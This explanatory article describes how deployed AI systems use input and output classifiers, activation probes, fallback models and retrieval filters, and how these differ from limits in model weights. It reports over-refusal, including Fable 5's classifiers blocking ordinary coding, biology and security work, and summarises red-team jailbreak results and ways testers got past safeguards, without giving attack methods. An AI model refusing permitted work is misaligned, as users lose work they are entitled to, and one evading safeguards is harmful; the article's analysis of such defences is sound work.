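# How deployed AI systems block, filter and rewrite answers, and how this differs from limits in the model itself

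## From a question to the answer on the screen

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT consists of a language model, which is a large neural network that produces text, and the software around it. This software passes the user's question to the model, often after running a web search, checks the model's input and output, and displays the result. When an answer is missing or incomplete, the cause can be in the model or in the surrounding software. The model may never have learned the fact, or its training may have left it with a tendency to refuse. Or the model could have answered, but a filter outside it blocked the question, removed the one web page that mattered, or replaced the finished text. Users often cannot tell which of these happened, but the repair depends on the cause. An operator can remove a filter without changing the model, while a gap in what the model learned requires more training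 or a document that supplies the missing information.

The usual words for the two sides are *model* and *system*. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found no consistent distinction between the two. They propose defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture (the layout of the calculation), and a system as one or more models plus an interface, the configuration that connects them and any additional components. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which joins several models of different sizes to a chat interface, content processing and web access. So the *underlying model* is the trained network that a system calls, and the *deployed system* is that network together with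 its instructions, search tools, filters and interface.

### What training leaves in the model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. It takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, Anthropic's family of models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The network calculates a probability for every token that might come next. During *pretraining*, developers run it over a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is wrong. Whatever the model learns about chemistry, French or household appliances is stored in the weights, rather than in a separate collection of pages that it can look up.

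Some developers publish their models' weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such releases, describes weights as the numerical parameters that capture what a model has learned, and notes that publishing them lets others reuse or modify the model. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model but not the developer's search tools or filters, unless the developer publishes those too.

A freshly pretrained network continues text but is not much good at answering questions, so developers train it further. They fine-tune it on chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank sample answers and training pushes the model towards the kind that ranked higher. All of this changes the same weights. It shapes what the model tends to say as well as what it is able to say, and trained refusals mostly come from this stage. (Developers can also keep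 a subject out of the training text, or try to remove it afterwards.)

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date at which its training text stops, but its knowledge may become unreliable before then. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists August 2025 as the end of the training data but May 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge. The gap probably arises because people keep writing about an event for months, so the training data contains little about the last weeks before the cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page gives May 2026 for both dates. That model was released on July 24, so its training data already lacked about two months of events on its first day. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that a model may give inaccurate information about anything after its cutoff, so a gap in what the model learned can produce a wrong answer as easily as an "I don't know".

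### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks whether her dehumidifier has been recalled, and its maker published a recall notice three weeks ago. The steps below follow the stages in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, with some stages split up. It documents NeMo Guardrails, a developer toolkit for adding checks around a language model. Real products leave out some of these steps or run them in a different order.

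The system first runs the question through an input check, which may be a fixed rule or a safety classifier (a separate detector that scores the text against a policy). According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, the check can reject the input, which stops all further processing, so the question never reaches the model. It can also alter the input, for instance by masking private data or rephrasing. If the check rephrases the question, the model answers the new wording, which is not exactly what the user asked.

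Next the system assembles the instructions. Most products put a standing text, the *system prompt*, before every conversation. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of these prompts, sorts their contents into seven topics, including rules about safety and law, and facts about the operating environment, such as the time and the available tools. The model's weights contain no clock, so it needs to be given the date to work out when "three weeks ago" was.

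Instructions, conversation and any retrieved documents make up the *context*, the text that the model receives for one request. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's glossary compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the text used in training. Claude Opus 4.5 has a context window of 200,000 tokens, or roughly 700,000 characters, and Claude Opus 5 has one of a million tokens. Text in the context affects the current answer but does not change the model's weights.

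The next step is *retrieval*, in which software sends a query to a web search engine or a document store and gets candidate pages back. Either the surrounding software writes the query or the model does, by calling a search tool. For the dehumidifier, the search might return the maker's notice, a shop listing, two reviews and a forum thread. The search might also not happen, because an administrator can disable web search for an entire organisation, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*.

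A retrieval filter selects which search results go into the context. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* describes a check at this point that can alter a chunk (a passage cut from a document) or reject it, which keeps it out of the prompt. Suppose the filter admits pages only from approved sites, and the maker's site is not one of them. The model then gets the shop listing and the reviews, but not the maker's notice.

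The model generates its answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the pick is. Even at temperature zero, identical inputs may produce different outputs, according to Anthropic's glossary. Operators can also use decoding constraints, which restrict the picks so that the output follows a required format. *Answer Engineering* (2026), a paper about steering text during generation, lists these constraints alongside prompts, guardrails and checks on the finished text as ways to control a model at run time.

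An output check then examines the draft. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed four large providers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) and found that each has some version of this check, built in a different way. One sells a configurable product, one enforces the check on its own servers, one offers a free classifier that developers call themselves, and one provides adjustable thresholds for each category of harm.

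The check may block the draft, or the system may rewrite it, for example by removing a phone number, adding a warning or softening a sentence. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* groups filtering, editing and blocking under a single output stage. It still helps to distinguish rewriting from blocking, because users can usually tell when an answer has been blocked but may not notice that one has been rewritten. Finally, the interface displays the result. Some interfaces show the text while the model is still generating it, so a late edit can replace words the user has already read.

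### The path as a formula

Write q for the question and S(q) for the search results. F is the retrieval filter, so F(S(q)) is the set of documents that survive selection. M is the underlying model and θ (theta) stands for its weights. R is the rewriting step. The displayed answer is then

R(M_θ(q, F(S(q))))

unless a block, B, intervenes, in which case the user gets an error, a fixed message or nothing. If B acts on the question, M_θ never runs. If it acts on the draft, M_θ has done its work and the result goes to waste. When a system has no rewriting step, R simply returns the draft unchanged.

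The formula simplifies in a few places. It omits the standing instructions, which are part of the model's input along with q, because they stay the same from one question to the next. It shows the inner part running once, but a system that searches, looks at the results and searches again runs it several times. The output of M_θ is sampled from a range of possible answers, so two different replies to the same question do not prove that anyone changed anything.

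In the formula, an operator can change F, R or B without changing θ. All three are forms of *inference-time mediation*, meaning steps that block, select or alter something while the system is answering a request. The checks can run without the model. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* documents a service address where a developer can run messages through the configured checks without generating a response. A *model-level limit*, by contrast, lies in θ, so it is present in every system that uses those weights.

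Changing only the instructions can substantially change a model's behaviour. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 1,350 pairs of requests about 150 political topics, once with no added instructions and once on claude.ai, whose system prompt directs the model to treat different viewpoints even-handedly. A second Claude model graded the answers. Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of cases without the prompt and 60.2% with it. The older Sonnet 5 rose from 45.7% to 52.9%. Someone who tested only the website would have wrongly concluded that Sonnet 5.5 also acknowledged other views more often than Sonnet 5 without the prompt.

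Conversely, a fix to the system may leave the problem in the model's weights. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data for training. OpenAI added disclosures and the service came back. Sun and colleagues, who give this example, note that the personal data may already have been embedded in the model, which the disclosures did not change.

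### Four questions inside "the AI doesn't know"

A user who hears nothing about the recall will probably conclude that the AI doesn't know about it. That sentence runs four questions together.

| Question | Where the answer lies | How the recall could go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the knowledge in the weights? | θ | The maker published the notice after the training data ended. |
| Is the evidence in the context? | F(S(q)) | The search found the notice and the filter dropped it, or nobody ran a search. |
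| Is the model disposed to say it? | θ, together with the instructions | The notice is in the context, but the model declines to give product-safety advice. |
| Does the user get to see it? | B and R | The model reported the recall, and an output check blocked the draft or a rewrite cut the sentence. |

These questions do not carry equal weight. Knowledge in the weights and evidence in the context can stand in for each other: a model that never learned of the recall can still report it from a document, and a model that learned of it in training needs no document. Disposition and display are both indispensable. Roughly, then, the recall reaches the user if it is in the weights *or* in the context, *and* the model is disposed to state it, *and* nothing removes it on the way out. (Only roughly, because a model can also overlook or misread a document that it has.)

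Tests do not always separate these questions. Anthropic asked its models factual questions on 41 subjects and marked each answer right, wrong or declined. The test was *closed-book*, meaning the models could not look anything up, so retrieval could not affect the results. An *open-book* test supplies documents. Even in a closed-book test, a declined answer is ambiguous, because the model may lack the fact, or the fact may be in the weights but training has made the model cautious about stating it.

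Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. They analysed 156,486 replies to requests of the form "Tell me about" a named political figure, from 14 models in up to six languages. About 3.3% were refusals. They attribute error messages and canned refusals (fixed texts that stand in for the model's answer) to moderation rules outside the model, and refusals that the model writes itself to fine-tuning. Both attributions are sensible, but they acknowledge that they are assumptions. They also looked for replies that silently left out something most other models mentioned. They make no claim about what caused these omissions, because it is often impossible, they write, to assess whether an omission was intended. A further 8.8% of the replies, more than twice the share of refusals, failed to match a reference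 text on the person, and they counted those as hallucinations.

### Discussing a subject and having the evidence

The same assistant will probably do well on general questions about dehumidifier recalls. It can explain what a recall is, why a faulty appliance might catch fire and where to find the serial number, because thousands of training documents cover such things. Good answers to these questions don't show that the model has the notice from three weeks ago. That notice is a single document published after the model's training ended, and the filter kept it out of the model's context.

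People confuse the model with the system around it. One user sees the assistant talk fluently about recalls and infers that nothing can be keeping recall notices from reaching it. Another sees it fail to mention the notice and infers that someone trained it to avoid the subject. The retrieval filter in the example is consistent with both observations, and a user who pasted the notice into the chat might well get a good summary of it.

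The assistant's own account does not settle the matter either. M_θ receives only F(S(q)), not S(q), so it cannot tell what was removed unless the system adds a note. A reply such as "I found no recall for this product" can describe the context accurately while badly misrepresenting what is on the web. Detecting this requires comparing what the search returned with what the model received. Ansari lists logs of both among the mechanisms now in commercial use, but cautions that nothing in them would reveal tampering. The comparison matters more as a model ages. Claude Opus 4.5 was still available in October 2026, more than a year after its training data ended, and for events since then it depends on what the surrounding system finds and lets through.

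## Blocking a question or an answer

Software usually scores a text and blocks the request if the score exceeds a cut-off, called the *threshold*. The designer chooses which text to score, what does the scoring, where to set the threshold and whether to wait for the complete answer. These choices determine how many harmless questions the software blocks along with the harmful ones.

### Which text to check

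Checking only the question saves computation, because the system doesn't generate an answer to a question it blocks. But the question may not reveal what the answer will contain, as when a user asks the model to continue an earlier list. Checking only the answer avoids this problem but leaves out the context needed to judge it. The same paragraph about a toxic plant could be a reply to a worried dog owner or to someone asking about poisoning a neighbour.

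Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put one classifier on the question and another on the answer to stop Claude models from giving out information useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past this pair, sometimes with answers that looked harmless without the question. They replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which scores the question first and then scores the answer together with the question while the model is still writing.

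Paid testers attacked both designs. They found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the pair, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. An attack counted as a serious failure if it worked on more than five of eight forbidden questions, drawing out at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The exchange classifier's failure rate per attempt was about half the pair's, but the numbers are small. At the pair's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four failures. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read every answer.

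The checks can also cover text the user never typed. In Claude's apps, they cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If the search for the dehumidifier recall returned a forum thread about arson, that thread could in principle trigger a block, and the user would get a refusal to an innocent question about her appliance.

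### Word lists, classifiers and probes

The simplest check is a word list, which blocks any text containing a listed term. It is fast, uses almost no computing power, and lets anyone who has the list see exactly why a request failed. But it ignores meaning. A list that contains "kill" will block a programmer's question about how to kill a process (the ordinary term for ending a program), and it will miss a threat in Welsh unless someone has added the Welsh words.

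A safety classifier learns from examples instead. Sharma and colleagues began with a *constitution*, a set of plain-language rules that sort content into allowed and forbidden kinds. For instance, the rules allowed explanations of high-school chemistry but forbade help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers of each kind. The researchers created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in known styles of attack. They added harmless texts and trained language models on the whole collection to act as classifiers. To change the policy, they could edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the underlying model.

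Another option is to use the underlying model's internal activity. As the model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, its *activations*. A *linear probe* multiplies each of these by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ (sigma) is a function that maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed a to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized open model, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

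A probe depends closely on the model's weights, since a new model has different activations and needs a new probe. But the probe doesn't change the weights, and the operator can switch it off, so its blocks are inference-time mediation rather than a model-level limit.

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors of this kind with separate classifiers on eight collections of prompts. The paper's detector stores the typical activations for safe and for unsafe prompts at several layers and measures which a new prompt is closer to. The paper scored each method by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that were right. On one open model, OLMo2, the detector averaged 90.2, compared with 88.9 for the best separate classifier. On three other open models it averaged between 86.0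 and 88.3, below that classifier but above the other four. It added less than 0.001% to the computation needed to read a prompt.

It also flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, which the researchers describe as not many. That rate does little damage in collections rich in harmful prompts, but it would be a serious problem in real traffic, which consists almost entirely of harmless requests.

### Setting the threshold when harm is rare

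A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The first version that Sharma and colleagues tested refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product. For a later version, they tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most attacks while keeping wrong flags under fixed limits. For example, the classifiers could raise the rate of wrong refusals in everyday multi-turn conversations by at most half a percentage point.

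Limits that small are necessary because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It would block 95 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so only about 16% of its blocks would be correct. If the false positive rate rose to 0.5%, it would block about 5,000 harmless requests, and only about 2% of its blocks would be correct. At the 1% rate that Chrabąszcz and colleagues found, the share would be just under 1%.

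In general, with N requests, h of them harmful, a catch rate s and a false positive rate f,

share of blocks that are right = s·h / (s·h + f·(N − h))

If the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, the share of correct blocks would rise only from 16% to 17%. That share depends far more on how common harmful requests are. If the million requests included 1,000 harmful ones instead of 100, about 66% of blocks would be correct.

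In the invented case, a person who is blocked has most likely asked something harmless, so an auditor cannot treat the block as evidence that the request was dangerous. The filter denies 500 people in a million an answer and stops 95 harmful requests. It may still be worthwhile, depending on what those 95 requests could have led to. Most people would accept this tradeoff to block help with a nerve agent, but not to block rude poems.

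Wrong blocks affect some users more than others, which the calculation doesn't account for. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. When the average is one wrong block in 2,000 requests, a chemist can still get several a day while a novelist gets none.

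### Before display or while the text streams

An operator can hold back an answer until the model has finished it. The check can then use the whole text, but the user sees nothing in the meantime. Most chat products instead show the text as the model writes it and run the check at the same time. When the score crosses the threshold, the system stops the stream. By then the user has already seen the beginning of the answer, though some apps, including DeepSeek's, have then removed it from the screen.

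A system that checks an answer as it streams has to judge it before it is finished. Sharma and colleagues trained their answer classifier to predict at every token whether the complete answer would be harmful. A single mistaken prediction anywhere in a long reply is enough to cut it off, and this can't be undone. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging their probe's scores over 16 tokens during training and using a running average in deployment, so that one odd word is not enough to stop an answer.

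They also changed the training penalty so that it falls mainly on the places where the probe is most confident of harm. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same few sentences, but the training label applies to the whole text. Ordinary training would therefore push the score for that shared opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is dangerous. With the changed penalty, the probe can give the opening a low score and raise the score later if the text turns dangerous. More attacks got through without these two changes.

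The surrounding software also has to stop sending text once the classifier flags it. During the 2025 trial, one tester appeared to have broken the system completely because the software kept sending up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the harmful text.

### What Anthropic's classifiers caught and cost

For that trial, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the guarded model with ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for an attack that worked on all of them. The researchers estimate that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours, and they received 113 reports. No reported attack got at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers on all ten questions. But this version of the guarded model also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence about a product that people would use.

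The practical version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. Software-generated attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model's trained refusals alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. According to Anthropic, a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, a method of attack that works across many forbidden questions.

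The researchers also compared the layers of defence on a sample of the testers' prompts. A model without safety training gave harmful detail in response to about 16% of them, and a model with safety training to about 14%. Adding a check on the question reduced this to 2%, and checking the answer as well reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the software around the model. The sample probably understates the effect of trained refusals, though, because many testers had reworded their questions to look innocent, which gave a model less reason to refuse.

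The main change in 2026 was to stop running a computationally heavy classifier on all traffic. In Cunningham and colleagues' final design, a probe scores every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The system then blends the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm at that stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't by itself block the user's answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this approach to a system that Viola and Jones built in 2001 to detect objects in images, in which a simple test quickly ruled out most of the candidates.

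Cunningham and colleagues measured four designs:

| Design | Added computing cost (question-and-answer pair = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

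The drop in computation is large, although newer models and more efficient software account for part of it. The drop in refusals is smaller than the paper suggests by comparing its 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, because the 0.38% came from a different version and a different sample of traffic. In the researchers' own comparison of the designs, the older one flagged 0.073%, and both intermediate designs flagged less than the final one.

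The researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025 without letting it block anything, and counted the flags. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic on for further checking, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. This is also not a false positive rate, because the researchers do not report how many of those requests were harmless. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attack attempts, and again one event is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

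### What happens after a block

The system can return an error, show a canned refusal or pass the request to another model, the *fallback*. An error looks like a breakdown, so the user may try again. A user who recognises a refusal as canned can tell that a rule was applied. A fallback is more useful because it produces an answer, but the user needs to know that a different model wrote it.

Anthropic documents its own arrangement in unusual detail. As of October 2026, six Claude models have classifiers that can decline a request, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A developer whose program sends such a request does not get an error. The reply has the code 200, the web's standard signal for success, and a field that gives the reason for stopping as "refusal". Software that watches only for errors will never notice these blocks, so Anthropic advises developers to count refusals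 separately. A second field usually names the policy area:

| Category | What it covers | Charged if the block comes before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, exploits and similar | No |
| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods and similar | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
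| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for blocks before output only in the categories where it measures few false positives. It presumably still sees more wrong blocks in cybersecurity, although it publishes no false-positive rate for any category. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes the model's launch in June, when there were three categories and no charge for any block before output. It also explains that a refusal by the model itself returns the same "refusal" marker, so only the category identifies a classifier. The category can be empty, in which case the cause is unknown.

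A reply blocked before any output is empty, while one blocked mid-stream leaves a fragment, which Anthropic tells developers to discard. With fallback switched on, another model takes over. If the program streams the reply, the new model continues from where the blocked one stopped, so the finished answer contains text from both. If the program waits for the complete reply, the system drops the fragment and the new model starts from the beginning.

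Developers have to request fallback, either by naming up to three models or by accepting Anthropic's default for each category. The default has no fallback for reasoning_extraction, so refusals in that category stand. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal. Whether a question gets an answer can therefore depend on how busy the fallback model is, even when neither model nor the policy has changed.

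The reply includes a field naming the model that produced the returned message, a marker in the text where one model took over from another, and a usage log listing each attempt. After a conversation has fallen back, the system sends later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour, provided that those requests also allow fallback. Replies to these turns have no marker because the original model never runs, so only the model field and the usage log show which model answered. An auditor who follows a blocked question with a harmless one in the same conversation may be testing a different model without realising it.

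In Claude's own apps, fallback is on by default. According to Anthropic, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the message that triggered the check is still in the conversation and can trigger it again. Users can turn fallback off, but then a block pauses the conversation.

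The rules differ from model to model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude Opus 5 itself answers dual-use biology questions (those useful for both good and harmful ends), under safeguards like those of the older Opus 4.8. When users ask the more capable Opus 5.5 such questions, Opus 5 answers instead. For both models, Opus 4.8 handles risky cybersecurity requests. A newer model can therefore appear to know less virology than its predecessor because Anthropic has restricted it for being more capable.

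### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of vetted users. If Mythos 5 answers a question that a classifier blocks on Fable 5, the limit is in the system, not the model's weights. At launch, Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, as did most biology and chemistry questions of any kind. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would catch harmless requests and said that under 5% of sessions had any request sent to Opus 4.8.

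Security professionals objected at once. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post, SC Media reported. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that a request to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. it-daily's *False Positives* collected similar reports from programmers, especially those working in C, C++ and Rust. They reported that a search for unused lines of code could trigger the switch to the older model, as could words such as "vulnerable", "hook" and "unsafe", which is an ordinary keyword in Rust. If the reports are right, a classifier trained to judge meaning sometimes reacted to individual words, much as a word list would.

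*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it considers probably harmless. The company calls this band of requests the *safety margin*, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Classifiers make mistakes, and attackers look for them. With a wide margin, a request that slips past the classifier will more often be borderline than dangerous.

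In an incident in June, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. It said the method had reached only into the safety margin, but it still trained a new classifier to block the method. The classifier did so more than 99% of the time, though Anthropic admitted that it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. A critic could fairly reply that blocking what weaker models will do anyway protects nobody directly. The margin protects people only by keeping attackers further from the abilities that other models lack, and the extra blocking mostly affects programmers and defenders.

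Some of the complaints are about blocks that Anthropic did not want either. Its later account of the cyber safeguards lists secure coding and debugging among the uses that the classifiers are not meant to stop, and attributes any such blocks to the margin. Anthropic does intend to block penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), although many professionals do this work daily, because the classifier cannot verify who is asking or what permission they have. Better training might fix the blocks on debugging, but it would not fix those on penetration testing, because the text does not contain the missing information.

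The reasoning on biology was similar. Growing a dangerous pathogen can be a step towards a vaccine or a weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology because refining the classifier before release would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. That argument is reasonable for people who don't work in biology, but it only supports a temporary block.

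On August 7 Anthropic announced a retrained classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, now Opus 5. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful content, but gives no figure for how much more the classifier misses. It has also opened a programme that gives verified life-science organisations looser safeguards. Verification supplies some of the information about the user that a classifier lacks.

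Cybersecurity has changed less. Anthropic still tells Fable users to expect frequent fallbacks, even on routine security work. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 also limited help with developing frontier AI models, at first without telling users, and that when Anthropic agreed to make those safeguards visible, it warned that users might see more false positives.

The complaints are anecdotal, and Anthropic's averages can't confirm or refute them. Its figure of under 5% of sessions covers all users, including the many who never ask about code or biology, and Anthropic has not published the rate for those who do. The figure also can't be compared with the 0.05% for the Constitutional Classifiers, which is a share of single requests under a narrower policy, whereas a session may contain hundreds of requests.

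### Whose score is it?

Fallback also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. If Opus 4.8 answers some of the questions in a test of Fable 5, the evaluator has to decide whether those answers count. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, describes how several organisations dealt with this in June 2026.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, counted every answer, whichever model produced it. About 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, went to a fallback model, and Fable 5 came first with a blended score of 64.9. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of results that included fallback answers and another that marked every refusal as a failure. The choice made little difference on its overall index, where Fable 5 scored 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without. But on GPQA Diamond, a set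 of graduate-level science questions, removing fallback lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th. The gap of almost 38 points is the share of questions that Fable's classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly.

The higher GPQA score comes from two models working in turn, and the lower one, 55.56%, comes from a model behind a filter that stopped it from answering much of the test. Neither score measures the knowledge in Fable's weights, so reading 55.56% as a gap in scientific knowledge would mistake a block for a limit in the model. The lower score is still accurate for a developer who hasn't set up fallback, because that developer's users would get no answer to the blocked questions.

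Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, tried to score the two models separately. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, close to the 23.8% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and well above the 15.8% of Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had brought in Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. The paper also reports that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. The overall pass rate implies that nearer 15% were diverted to Opus 4.8, so refusals and diverted tasks were probably counted differently. Separate scores are more informative than a combined one, but getting them required searching the logs, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate entry and not in the answer.

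The tasks that Fable 5 completed alone are also a skewed sample, because they are the ones its classifiers let through and so include less biology and security work than the full test. These evaluators compared all the models on that same subset, which makes the ranking fair for those tasks but doesn't show how Fable 5 would have done on the rest. Only a test without the classifiers could show that, and independent evaluators had no access to Mythos 5.

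All these scores date from around the launch. Anthropic has since retrained the cybersecurity classifier to block more and the biology classifier to block less, so the same tests would probably give different results today even though the underlying model is the same.

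## Filtering what the system retrieves

A retrieval filter removes documents before they reach the model. The user still gets an answer, and it may read well, so the omission is usually harder to notice than when a classifier blocks a request. A document passes through several steps on its way from the web or a company's files into the model's context, and it can drop out at any of them.

### Whether to search, and for what

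A system may answer a question without searching. In the tools that OpenAI and Anthropic offer developers, the model usually determines whether a search is needed. Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists recent events, current prices, and products or people that may have changed as reasons for Claude to search. For established facts, mathematics and creative writing, Claude answers directly. Developers can steer this through the system prompt, cap the number of searches, or leave search out altogether. If search is left out of one of OpenAI's agent tools, asking for it in the prompt has no effect, according to OpenAI's *Web search*.

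If the system doesn't run a search, it retrieves no documents. A developer can tell because the reply contains no record of a search, but someone using a chat app may notice only that the answer has no citations. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, cite a test by Sahil Kale in which four models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that needed a search. They answered the remaining 6% to 13% without using the web, although nobody had filtered anything.

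When the model does search, the wording of its query limits which pages can match. Walters and colleagues give an example from GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. They told it the date was August 8, 2026, and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had held that job since March 1. The model ran one search, which included Chriss's name and covered only paypal.com. It got 18 results, opened none of them, and answered that the claim was accurate, citing an outdated article on the company's own site. The model, not an operator, had restricted the search to that site by writing a domain filter into its query.

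Developers can check for this, because Anthropic's tool returns the query with the answer. OpenAI's tool usually does too, but OpenAI warns that it sometimes doesn't.

A search engine can return only the pages in its index, the collection it has already gathered. The company that runs it controls what it gathers and how often, and site owners can turn away its crawler, the program that collects pages. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to download every page that ten AI models had cited, while following the sites' rules for automated visitors. They retrieved pages from 58.3% of nearly 400,000 addresses, and most of the failures were on forums and question-and-answer sites. A search engine may have better access than a research crawler, but such refusals limit what its index can include.

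Developers can narrow the index further by setting OpenAI's tool to search only saved pages, not the live web. A recall notice that the dehumidifier's maker published this morning would be missing from the results until OpenAI updated its saved pages. The setting appears in the developer's request, but nothing in the results shows that a page is missing.

### Domain lists and permissions

Anthropic and OpenAI both let developers limit searches by domain. Anthropic accepts a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones, but not both in the same request. OpenAI accepts a list of up to 100 domains and also applies it to their subdomains. The choice of list matters most for sites the developer never considered, because only an allow list excludes them. For example, a developer who allows only three consumer-safety sites excludes a recall notice on the manufacturer's site without having decided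 to.

OpenAI's tool can return a list of *sources*, the addresses that the search retrieved, which is often longer than the list of citations in the answer. Comparing the two lists shows which pages the model had available but did not cite. A page that the domain filter excluded should be on neither list. In Anthropic's tool, a search that matches nothing returns an empty list rather than an error. The result would look the same whether the web had nothing on the subject or the allow list had excluded every page that did. The developer can find out which by repeating the search without the allow list, but the user normally can't.

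Domain filters can also let blocked sites through. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases, about 6%. This is one person's account of one setup, but it is a reason to check the source list rather than rely on the settings.

Inside a company, the main filter is usually the user's access permissions. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that draws on an organisation's documents, emails and chats. According to Microsoft, it surfaces only material that the user has permission to view. If only one of two colleagues can open a confidential project folder, they can ask the same model the same question and get different answers. The person who set the folder's permissions controls this filter, perhaps without having thought about AI.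 It may also be right to hide the filtering from the user, because a notice that a matching folder was withheld would reveal that the folder exists.

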